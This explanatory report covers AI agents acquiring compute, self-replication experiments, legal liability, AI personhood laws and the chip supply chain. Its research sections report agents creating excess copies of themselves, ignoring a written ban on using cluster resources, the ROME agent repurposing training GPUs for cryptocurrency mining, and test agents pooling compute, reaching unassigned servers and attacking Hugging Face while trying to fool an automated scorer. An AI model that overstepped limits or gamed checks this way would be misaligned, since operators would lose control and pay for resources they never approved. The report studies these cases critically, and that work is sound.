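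Experts disagree about how far Palisade's result applies to real networks. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even a medium level of monitoring, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Experts who spoke to Live Science worried more about criminals using such agents than about agents getting out of control on their own.

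When an agent uses a hacked machine, the four acts behind an expansion are also divided differently. The owner unknowingly supplies the machine and pays for the electricity, and nobody authorises the expansion. An agent that gets its compute this way doesn't need to pass an identity check or stay within a quota.

An AI model may not need a data centre to copy itself. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, studied whether models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. In these Anthropic experiments, a model with 9 billion parameters ran inference on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps in replication, but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and stronger models could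 complete the whole sequence in simplified tests. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed some of the security steps from these tests. Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

They expect such a system to spread slowly, with the number of copies taking days to double. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become about a thousand in a month. A thousand TV boxes provide far less compute than a data centre, so this would be a poor way to train a better model. The greater danger is that nobody could switch the whole system off from one place.

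### Do models take more than the job needs?

None of these tests shows whether a model would take machines without being asked. The AI Security Institute suggested in 2025 that a lack of ability, rather than of motivation, may be the main barrier to models replicating in the wild. It based this on experiments in which models tried to disable oversight or copy their own parameters to pursue a goal.

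In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents would copy themselves during ordinary operations work. They ran 21 model variants, none newer than mid-2025, as agents on a Kubernetes cluster, where each agent could start more copies of itself. The instructions didn't mention copying. Each variant attempted each of two jobs ten times.

In the *overload* job, a service was responding too slowly, and the agent had to "take appropriate measures" to make it healthy. Three running copies were enough, so the researchers counted anything above three as overuse. In the *shrinking service* job, the agent had to keep a service continuously available while an automated process kept removing copies of it to free resources for the rest of the cluster. The agent succeeded only if it created a new deployment, a separately managed group of copies, which the process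 wasn't shrinking.

Overuse occurred in 71 of the 210 overload trials and in 67 of the 210 trials with a shrinking service. Agents successfully moved the service in only 25 of the shrinking-service trials. The table gives results for some better-known models.

| Model | Overload: trials with overuse | Overload: average copies added | Shrinking service: trials with overuse | Shrinking service: successful moves |
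|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 10 of 10 | 6.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 10 | 3.2 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 10 | 2.3 | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 10 | 3.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 10 | 2.0 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 10 | 2.0 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

GPT-4o exceeded the limit in only one overload trial, but its average implies that it added about 20 copies in that trial. A fixed maximum, like those used in autoscaling, would have stopped it. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out such controls, partly because many individual developers run agents without them.

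They concluded that more than half of the models had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication under pressure. The raw results support a claim like this, since 14 of the 21 variants overused resources in at least half their trials on at least one of the two jobs. But the results probably don't show a drive to expand.

Both jobs required copying. An agent had to run at least three copies to complete the overload job, and had to create a new deployment to complete the other. An engineer with the same instructions would also have made copies. Zhang and colleagues recognise that copying is legitimate here, so they measure excess copying.

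Much of the excess looks like error, though. The researchers examined the reasoning of a small model, Qwen3-8B, which had started a second copy of a service and found that the service was still unhealthy. The model considered whether the new copy was ready and whether the measurements were out of date, then checked before adding more. With its reasoning switched off, it tended to go straight to a larger number of copies, such as five. It overused resources in seven of ten trials without reasoning and five of ten with it, a small difference for so few trials. Other agents tried to expand a deployment that didn't exist, or expanded somebody else's service by mistake. Extra copies of an unrelated program would not help an agent that was trying to grow.

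The shrinking service caused similar confusion. In one trial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet created a new deployment with three copies, which was enough, then saw that the original was still shrinking and created another deployment. Its overuse rose from zero in the first job to 70 per cent in the second, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a sign that a threat can trigger aggressive strategies. However, the percentages aren't directly comparable, because overuse in the second job mainly meant creating unnecessary deployments rather than too many copies. Making a few spare copies is also a fairly natural response when an operator asks for uninterrupted service and something keeps deleting copies.

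A variation on the overload job was a better test of inclination. The researchers told four models that they were not permitted to consume or interfere with any of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies, and o4-mini made them in two trials, down from nine. Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in all ten trials, and Qwen3-32B, without reasoning, did so in nine. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models complied perfectly, but according to their figures only Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

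The agents were told to fix the service and not to use more of the cluster, but they couldn't fix it without using more. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-32B put the job ahead of the ban. That is a serious failure to respect a limit, and operators shouldn't rely on a written instruction to contain an agent's use of compute. But it isn't evidence that the models were trying to get compute for anything except the job. Claude Sonnet 4 made only the two extra copies that the job required.

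The researchers then warned the agents that they would be shut down if they failed. After this warning, o4-mini made copies in three of ten trials instead of two. Zhang and colleagues call this a concerning tendency to disregard constraints when self-preservation is at stake, but a difference of one trial could easily be chance. The other three models copied themselves as often as before.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the shrinking-service job again, as the new replication test, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a February 2026 report from the same laboratory, Shanghai AI Laboratory. They describe an agent's new deployment as a deliberate escape attempt, and Gemini's combination of heavy overuse and little success as particularly dangerous. Their results cover the same 21 variants and match the earlier figures exactly, so they don't confirm them independently. The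 team tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, for other risks but not in this job. The experiments therefore provide no direct evidence about models from 2026, which are much better at operating computers and may make fewer of these mistakes.

None of the agents obtained compute from outside, because the researchers had given them the cluster and the commands to use it. The copies also differed a lot in the hardware they used. A copy of an open model included its parameters and needed GPUs in the cluster. A copy of Claude or GPT-4o was only the agent's program, which sent requests to the developer's servers. Ten such copies might strain the cluster's network and scheduling but would use none of its GPUs.

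### The ROME case

A case from late 2025 is harder to explain as a clumsy attempt at an assigned task. A team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba was using reinforcement learning to train ROME, an agent for programming and other computer work. ROME practised on tasks in which it ran code inside supposedly isolated environments. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was consistent with cryptocurrency mining, which uses processors to earn digital coins.

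The team first suspected a faulty network setting or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. The team compared the times of the alerts with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In the model's logs, the team saw the agent start the actions that led to the traffic. It concluded that the agent was responsible for "the unauthorized repurposing of provisioned GPU capacity for cryptocurrency mining", which took compute away from training and raised costs. The agent had also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine. Neither the mining nor the connection was requested in the task prompts or needed to complete the tasks.

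The match in timing is good evidence that the agent's activity triggered the mining, but timing alone can't show that the agent chose to mine. If an agent downloads a program containing a hidden miner, the traffic will also begin while the agent is running code. The logs are stronger evidence because they record the agent's own commands, but in its account the team describes those commands only in general terms. The same team built the model, ran the servers and investigated the alerts. An outside investigator with the full logs could settle whether the agent knowingly started a miner. The team also doesn't report how many GPUs the mining used, how long it lasted, or whether it earned anything.

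Even if the team's interpretation is right, ROME didn't acquire new machines. It reallocated GPUs that Alibaba had already assigned to training to another use, without the agreement of anyone who had the authority to do so.

It is less clear why the agent mined. The team calls the events "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" suggests that mining helped the agent towards some goal, as extra processors would help Omohundro's chess robot. But the team also found that the tasks didn't require mining, and it doesn't explain how mining could have earned the agent a higher reward. Money could in principle buy compute, but the team doesn't report the agent trying to spend any. The mining may also have served no goal, since training by trial and error leads an agent to try many actions that achieve nothing, and some of these may happen to be harmful.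 In response, the team built security scenarios to train and test the agent's behaviour.

ROME is the best candidate for an AI system that used compute for something outside its assigned task. Its behavior is weak evidence of a goal to expand, because mining left less compute for its own training.

### Were these systems pursuing their tasks?

In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, test agents pooled the computing power of separate runs and reached servers they had not been given. Two METR employees and a contracted researcher spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of the agents' attempts to fool the test's automated scorer. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scorer worked.

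That motive favours the explanation that the agents sought compute to complete their assigned task, in a broad sense. OpenAI wanted them to solve the test honestly, but they pursued a high score by any means that worked. More machines and more cooperation made a high score easier to get, so the agents had a reason to use both without valuing compute in itself. METR's access makes this account more reliable than a company's description of its own models would be. However, METR's investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July, and did not include the earlier incidents in training or the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

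METR also found that some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments meant to produce information for the group. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do this unless it expected to benefit from what the others learned. The agents may have adopted the group's aim, which was still to defeat the scorer. If so, an agent's goal can widen beyond the task its operator assigned, and more compute can become useful to it.

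The existing evidence doesn't rule out that some agents would also keep extra compute for later use. In the overload job, for example, the agent's work was defined as complete once the service was healthy. Nobody asked it to shut down the extra copies, so researchers can't infer its motives from the fact that it left them running. They could learn more by asking the agent to release whatever it no longer needed, then giving it an unrelated task that required only one machine and checking whether it had kept the others.

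## Can an AI system buy or own compute in its own name, and who is liable?

An AI agent that keeps a rented server for its own later use is legally neither the server's owner nor its renter. AI systems are not legal persons, so they can't hold property, make contracts or owe money. The law does treat companies as persons, which is why Google can own a data centre. When an agent buys something, the purchase has to belong to the human or organisation behind it, according to Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur*.

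Usually that is the operator. It is less clear whether the operator must also pay when the agent buys something nobody wanted.

### Contracts made by software

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that recognizes contracts made by software. Section 14, which the West Virginia Legislature enacted as *Automated transaction*, lets two programs form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A program and a person can also form one. An operator therefore can't avoid a cloud bill just by showing that no human read the order.

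Section 14 doesn't identify who is bound by the contract or deal with a program that goes beyond its instructions. Ohio's version, reproduced in Trellis' *Automated transaction*, leaves the terms of the contract to other law. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* asks the practical question of when a person's earlier delegation, combined with what the agent later does, amounts to agreement.

Under the law of agency, a human agent acts on behalf of another person, called the principal. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a contract the agent makes binds the principal only if the agent acted within their actual or apparent authority. An agent has *actual authority* to do what the principal has permitted, and *apparent authority* if the principal's conduct gives the other side good reason to believe the agent has permission.

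Courts could apply these rules to AI agents by analogy, or treat the software as a tool whose actions count as its user's own. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* compares two cases in which the courts took the second approach. In one, the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine wanted the court to attribute a trading program's knowledge to its user. The other is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a British Columbia tribunal decided in February 2024.

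Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to a grandmother's funeral when Air Canada's chatbot gave wrong advice about claiming a reduced fare. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The tribunal held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports damages of $650.88.

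The tribunal handles small claims, so its decision carries little weight elsewhere, and the case was about wrong information rather than an unwanted purchase. Still, it clearly shows a company failing to pass responsibility to its own software.

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an agent that can shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon had obtained an order blocking it, but the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August 2026, as Vaughn (2026) reports in *The 9th Circuit’s Browser Analogy Leaves a Liability Vacuum*. The judges thought Amazon's claims under two anti-hacking laws were unlikely to succeed, but their decision doesn't settle who pays when an agent buys too much. The decision also depended on how Comet works, and it left AI providers open to claims in contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), according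 to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

### An agent that rents too many servers

Suppose a company tells an agent to spend at most $500 on servers but gives it a cloud key with no spending limit, and the agent spends $5,000.

The agent had actual authority for only the first $500. But the company gave it a valid key, and the cloud provider had no way of knowing about the limit. The provider therefore has a good argument from apparent authority, and the company probably owes the full $5,000. The contract would probably lead to the same result, because cloud providers' standard terms typically make customers responsible for all activity in their accounts, authorised or not. The company can ask for a reduction, as the DN42 operator did successfully, but it usually can't demand one.

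The provider's position is weaker if it knew about the limit. Google's payment protocol AP2 uses digitally signed "mandates" to record what a user has authorised, according to Linklaters' *Digital commerce redefined*. If an order came with a $500 mandate and the provider supplied $5,000 worth of servers anyway, it would struggle to claim that the agent appeared to have permission for the rest. A provider that promised to enforce a spending cap but didn't would have a similar problem. Mandates can also protect providers by giving them a record of what an agent was allowed to do, which may otherwise be hard to prove afterwards, especially if the agent passed the task to other agents.

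A principal can also become liable for an unauthorised purchase by *ratifying* it, or accepting it after the fact. If the company notices the extra servers and leaves them running to finish its analysis, a court may decide that it has ratified the purchase.

The company could then try to recover the $4,500 from whoever supplied the agent. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests that a firm offering an AI purchasing service could be the customer's legal agent, and liable if it exceeds its authority. That argument applies better to a firm selling a finished purchasing service than to a developer whose model the company connected to its own cloud key. The company would more likely have to prove negligence or a defective product to recover the money from such a developer.

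Even then, the developer's terms may limit what the company can recover, often to the fees it paid over the previous year. If those fees were $300, the company would still lose $4,200 of the $4,500.

Pinsent Masons advises retailers to add contract terms on authority, ratification and liability for purchases by AI agents. Total Retail warns that some of these purchases may not be enforceable against consumers, partly because it is unclear whether showing the terms to an agent counts as showing them to the customer.

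A provider that takes payment in advance can avoid most of these disputes. When an agent pays from a wallet through x402, the provider may never learn who is behind the purchase. If the operator lost interest or disappeared, the agent could keep buying compute until the wallet was empty. The agent would be deciding how to spend money that legally belonged to a person.

### Laws against AI personhood

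Some American states have passed laws to prevent AI systems from becoming legal persons. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Alexander and Caviola, 2026) counts four such laws, and bills in 12 states, since 2022.

Idaho became the first state to deny AI personhood in 2022, with a law that was mainly a response to campaigns for the rights of animals and nature. Under the Idaho Legislature's *Personhood Status*, AI "shall not be granted personhood", and neither shall environmental elements, nonhuman animals or inanimate objects. Existing companies keep their status. North Dakota passed a similar law in 2023.

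Under a Utah law that took effect in May 2024, no governmental entity may "grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI, bodies of water, the weather and several other things (Utah Legislature, *Legal personhood restricted*, 2024). The law defines legal personhood to include the rights and obligations of persons other than individuals, so the ban also rules out the more limited status that companies have. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged the law as a breach of the separation of powers, and the case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

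Tennessee joined them in April 2026. According to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), the word "person" in the state's code no longer covers AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware or any other machine.

None of these laws mentions compute, but a bill in Ohio comes close. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* (2025) would deny AI systems the legal capacity to own, control or hold title to any property, including financial accounts and digital assets. Anything an AI system earned or managed would belong to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". Those could be three different companies, and the bill doesn't specify whose claim comes first. The owner or user who directed the system would be responsible for any harm it caused, and its developer could be liable for defects.

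Ohio's *House Bill 469* was still in a House committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives. In November, Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* that lawmakers were unlikely to pass any AI rules before their December deadline.

Similar bills have stalled elsewhere. Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 in March 2026 for a bill to deny AI systems personhood, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) records no action after April. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, told HPPR that some of his AI proposals may return (*Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). Missouri's AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act, which resembles Ohio's bill, was not among the four laws Alexander and Caviola counted in September. That month, Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel proposed a law that would deny AI personhood and prevent people from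 using it as a shield from criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

Alexander and Caviola expect these laws to change little for now, because AI systems already have no legal rights. The laws mainly stop judges from creating such rights. The four laws also don't settle whether an AI system can run a company. A company can own a data centre, and if its human directors approved whatever an AI system proposed, the AI system would effectively control the compute. Ohio's bill would ban AI directors and managers, but it would be much harder to ban human directors who never disagree with the software.

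### The Beijing red lines

In March 2024, researchers including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a statement proposing limits on what AI systems may do, rather than on what they may own. They signed it in Beijing at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China, the West and elsewhere.

Two of the five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) directly concern compute. One is that an AI system should need a person's explicit approval and help to copy or improve itself, or to make new systems of similar or greater ability. The other is that it should not act to "unduly increase its power and influence".

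An agent crosses neither line by renting a server to finish a calculation, but it crosses the first if it rents one to run a copy of itself that no person has approved. Giving the agent an unrestricted cloud key may oblige the operator to pay for that server, but it is hardly explicit approval of a copy. The second line is vaguer because the statement doesn't define "unduly". Two extra servers for a large job seem reasonable and ten thousand don't, but the signatories gave no way to decide the cases in between.

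The statement has no legal force. In it, the group asked governments to register the largest training runs and developers to prove that their systems would not cross the lines. The group's London Declaration of 2026 concentrates on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, though it still includes a warning about losing control of autonomous systems, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

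### The case for letting AI systems own compute

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that denying property to advanced AI systems would make them more dangerous. The paper concerns future systems that are at least as capable as people and have goals their owners didn't intend. Under current law, an owner can take everything such a system earns, forbid it to trade, and delete it. The system therefore has little to gain from obeying the law, and a court has nothing to take from it as a penalty.

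They model the situation as a simple game. If humans and AI systems leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, they get 1,000 each. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did.

Contract rights would also let the two sides trade. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for compute to use as it liked. Property rights would let it keep the compute and sue anyone who destroyed it. Each trade is worth only 3 points to each side, but trade can continue, whereas a successful attack ends it. After 1,667 trades each side has more than 5,000 points, which is more than it would get from a successful attack.

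This works only if both sides are patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of giving later gains less weight, and write that including it would generally just mean more trades. But if each trade counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, the total can never exceed

3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000

and attacking remains the better choice however long trade lasts. The discount has to be below 0.06 per cent per trade for the total to pass 5,000. Thousands of trades a year could easily satisfy that condition. But a 0.1 per cent chance, at each trade, that the other side will end the relationship has the same effect as the discount, so mutual suspicion could be enough to destroy the peace. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even with contract rights, both sides attacking remains a stable outcome if each expects it of the other.

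The obvious objection is that a system with its own money could pay for its own growth. Suppose it sells the output of its servers, makes a monthly profit of 10 per cent of their cost, and spends it all on more servers. After two years it would have nearly ten times as many, without an operator approving any increase. Salib and Goldstein accept that AI systems could use their wealth to buy compute and become more capable. One might eventually become so powerful that it no longer needed to trade with people, and fighting it then would be far worse than fighting it earlier.

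They reply that rights would make little difference to weak systems, and that withholding rights would not restrain overwhelmingly powerful ones. For systems in between, their model makes conflict almost certain without rights, so at worst, granting rights would delay it. The reply depends on conflict being almost certain. If people could keep such systems under control by limiting their access to machines, then granting them property would remove a safeguard that was already keeping the peace.

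Salib and Goldstein would also attach duties to the rights. An AI system would need human oversight to improve its own capabilities, and might have to record what it used its compute for and give regulators copies of its parameters. It would have no right to copy itself freely. Penalties would depend on how far a violation helped it towards uncontrollable power, even if nobody had been harmed yet. Alexander and Caviola add that a judge might cut off a lawbreaking system's access to compute. These measures would slow the growth in the server example, but only if regulators could find the system's machines and tell what they were doing.

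Writers disagree about how much the law should rule out now. Alexander and Caviola doubt that today's language models should become legal persons, but they oppose blanket bans and suggest narrower laws, such as a ban on AI access to bank accounts or the stock market. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that personhood for frontier AI systems would be "both unjustified and disastrous".

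The case for letting current agents own compute is weak. Penalties deter a system that weighs them against its goals, but much of the excess compute agents have used so far seems to come from errors, such as misjudging a job, that a fine would not have prevented. Making the operator pay is more useful because the operator can restrict the agent's access key.

Whether to give AI systems property and contract rights would matter much more with more capable systems, because a system with those rights could request, authorise and pay for compute itself. It would need others only to supply the machines.

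## Who owns the chips, power and money, and who can refuse them?

Every company that develops AI systems needs somebody to sell or rent it machines, and so would an AI system with its own money. Only a few firms can make the chips, and lenders, electricity companies and local councils can stop an expansion even after a developer has signed a contract for it.

### From chip-making equipment to rented servers

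The supply chain begins in the Netherlands with ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuit features smaller than a virus on silicon. One of ASML's customers, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes nearly all the world's leading AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design their own chips but have TSMC make them. Huawei, which accounted for roughly 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025, uses a separate manufacturing chain because American export controls restrict its access to TSMC.

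An AI chip combines processing circuits, called logic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds them data quickly. Three companies make most HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins the logic and memory in a single package. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts memory at 63 per cent of the cost of a chip's components, up from 52 per cent in early 2024.

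Epoch AI found from its data on chip components that packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. By late 2025, the main bottleneck was probably memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic. An AI chip designer that needs more logic can therefore try to outbid the makers of phones and other devices. If it needs more memory or packaging, it has to take supply from another AI chip designer or wait for new factories.

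| Step | Main firms | Share | Whom they can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | ASML | All EUV machines | Chip factories, including TSMC's |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC | Nearly all leading AI chips | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Most HBM | Chip designers |
| Chip design | Nvidia, followed by Google | Nvidia: over 66% of AI computing capacity in late 2025 | Cloud providers, developers |
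| Data-centre sites | Cloud companies and independent builders such as TeraWulf | Many owners | Cloud providers, developers |
| Chip ownership and cloud rental | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle; Meta owns chips but has no cloud business | 71% of AI compute in late 2025 | Developers and other customers |
| Frontier development | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI | Probably under half of AI compute in use | Deployers and users |

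A firm in this chain would hurt itself by refusing a large customer outright, because it has few others of that size. If it runs short, it is more likely to deliver part of an order, deliver late or raise the price. Similarly, Google capped Meta's use of Gemini instead of ending it.

### Owners and users

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but buyers need time to install them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six.

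Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at that point, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned the most, about a quarter of the total. Epoch AI attributes Google's lead to TPUs, the AI chips the company designs for itself.

The companies that use the most compute for frontier AI are a different group. Epoch AI gives these estimates for December 2025:

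| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Main owners of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | SpaceX |

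The ranges are wide because developers rarely disclose which chips they have. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) says the estimates often start from electrical power or spending instead. The five central estimates total about 6.1 million chips, or 38 per cent of the 16 million that may have been running. Smaller developers, open models and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social networks probably used much of the rest.

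These figures go out of date quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than OpenAI's total capacity nine months earlier.

Google says about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which also runs Gemini for corporate customers. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gets slightly less than half of Google's total. Meta owned the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100 chips, but in mid-2025 it used around half of its AI computing power to recommend content and advertisements. It has since signed contracts to rent more from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips.

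Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns each chip to the company that controls it, without applying strict legal criteria of ownership. Outside investors jointly own some of the data centres it attributes to xAI. A technology company may also own a data centre outright but pledge it to lenders, who can claim it if the company fails to repay them.

### The shortage of spring 2026

Anthropic's annualised revenue, its current revenue projected over a full year, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its computing power could not have grown nearly as fast. A developer that quadruples its compute every year adds only about 41 per cent in a quarter:

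growth per quarter = 4^(1/4) ≈ 1.41

Revenue also depends on prices and on which models customers choose, so it isn't an exact measure of demand. But customers did notice the shortage. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. When Anthropic capped usage at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. Hourly GPU rental prices rose by around 30 per cent that year, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely causes.

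Anthropic had knowingly accepted this risk. Amodei said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute, because a company that did so could go bankrupt if demand fell short. He signalled that he would rather lose some customers for a while. The usage limits that customers met in April therefore resulted from how much capacity Anthropic had ordered before it knew how many customers it would have.

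In May, Anthropic agreed to rent more capacity from SpaceX, a competitor that develops the Grok models. The deal covers all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the larger Colossus 2, where SpaceX was training Grok 5 at the time. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported a price of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower payments for the first two months.

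If that money bought only Colossus 1, Anthropic would be paying about $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour. Epoch AI assumed $1.50 to $3 when it estimated the cost of GPT-4.5. The money also buys a share of Colossus 2, so the actual price is lower, but Epoch AI still thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

Either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). The headline figure of $45 billion therefore overstates their commitment, since only about three months of payments, or $3.75 billion, are certain at any time. A frontier training run can last longer than 90 days, so SpaceX could give notice on the first day of a rival's run and take back the machines before it finished. SpaceX would then lose $15 billion a year, which gives it a strong reason not to do this unless it came to value the chips more for its own models.

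### How Anthropic financed a gigawatt

A developer that wants capacity nobody has built yet must persuade others to pay for it years in advance. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one example. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, although its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Different groups of lenders financed the chips and the buildings to house them.

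To finance the chips, investors led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages committed $34.5 billion in loans to AI XPV Platform, a company set up for this one transaction. AI XPV Platform buys racks of Google TPUs, with a total power of more than a gigawatt, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic requested the racks and will use them, but AI XPV Platform owns them. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans, and if it stops paying, the lenders can claim the racks.

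The lenders had to judge whether a young company would still be paying in 2031. Broadcom, which profits when Google's TPUs sell, made the decision to lend easier by guaranteeing most of the debt.

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

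Suppose Anthropic defaulted while it still owed the full amount, and the racks then sold for $20 billion. That money would go to the A1 and A2 lenders, who are owed $30 billion. Broadcom would pay them the remaining $10 billion, and the B lenders would lose everything. Broadcom's maximum liability is reportedly $29 billion, so the A lenders would be repaid in full as long as the racks sold for at least $1 billion.

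The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders, or $660 million a year on the $24 billion of A2 debt. Broadcom's guarantee of that debt is worth at most that much, because the A2 lenders also accept a lower rate in return for being repaid first. Without a guarantor, Anthropic might have got the machines at a considerably higher price. Some investors were willing to rely on Anthropic itself, since they lent $4.5 billion without a guarantee.

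Five other companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build the data centres, which will have 1,428 megawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings and supply the space to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

| Site | Builder | Capacity | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion |
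| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.3 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.7 billion |

TeraWulf has promised to complete the buildings at Lake Mariner. Fluidstack starts paying rent on each building when TeraWulf delivers it, under a ten-year lease that Fluidstack can extend twice. Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares in return for its guarantee. The lenders still charge 7.75 per cent, which suggests they see some risk of delays or of losses that Google won't cover.

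The racks also arrive in stages. AI XPV Platform expects to draw the money in about 16 instalments over a little more than a year, so that the debt grows roughly in step with the machines that secure it. It should have spent around $24 billion by summer 2027. Anthropic's request in November 2025 passed through lenders, guarantors, builders and a landlord, and the chips will be running well over a year after it was made.

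Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. The case supports this conclusion for a developer whose suppliers will guarantee its debts. Most developers don't have a supplier like Google or Broadcom to do that, and the guarantors' own costs are growing. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by the five largest cloud and internet companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

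### What the share sale paid for

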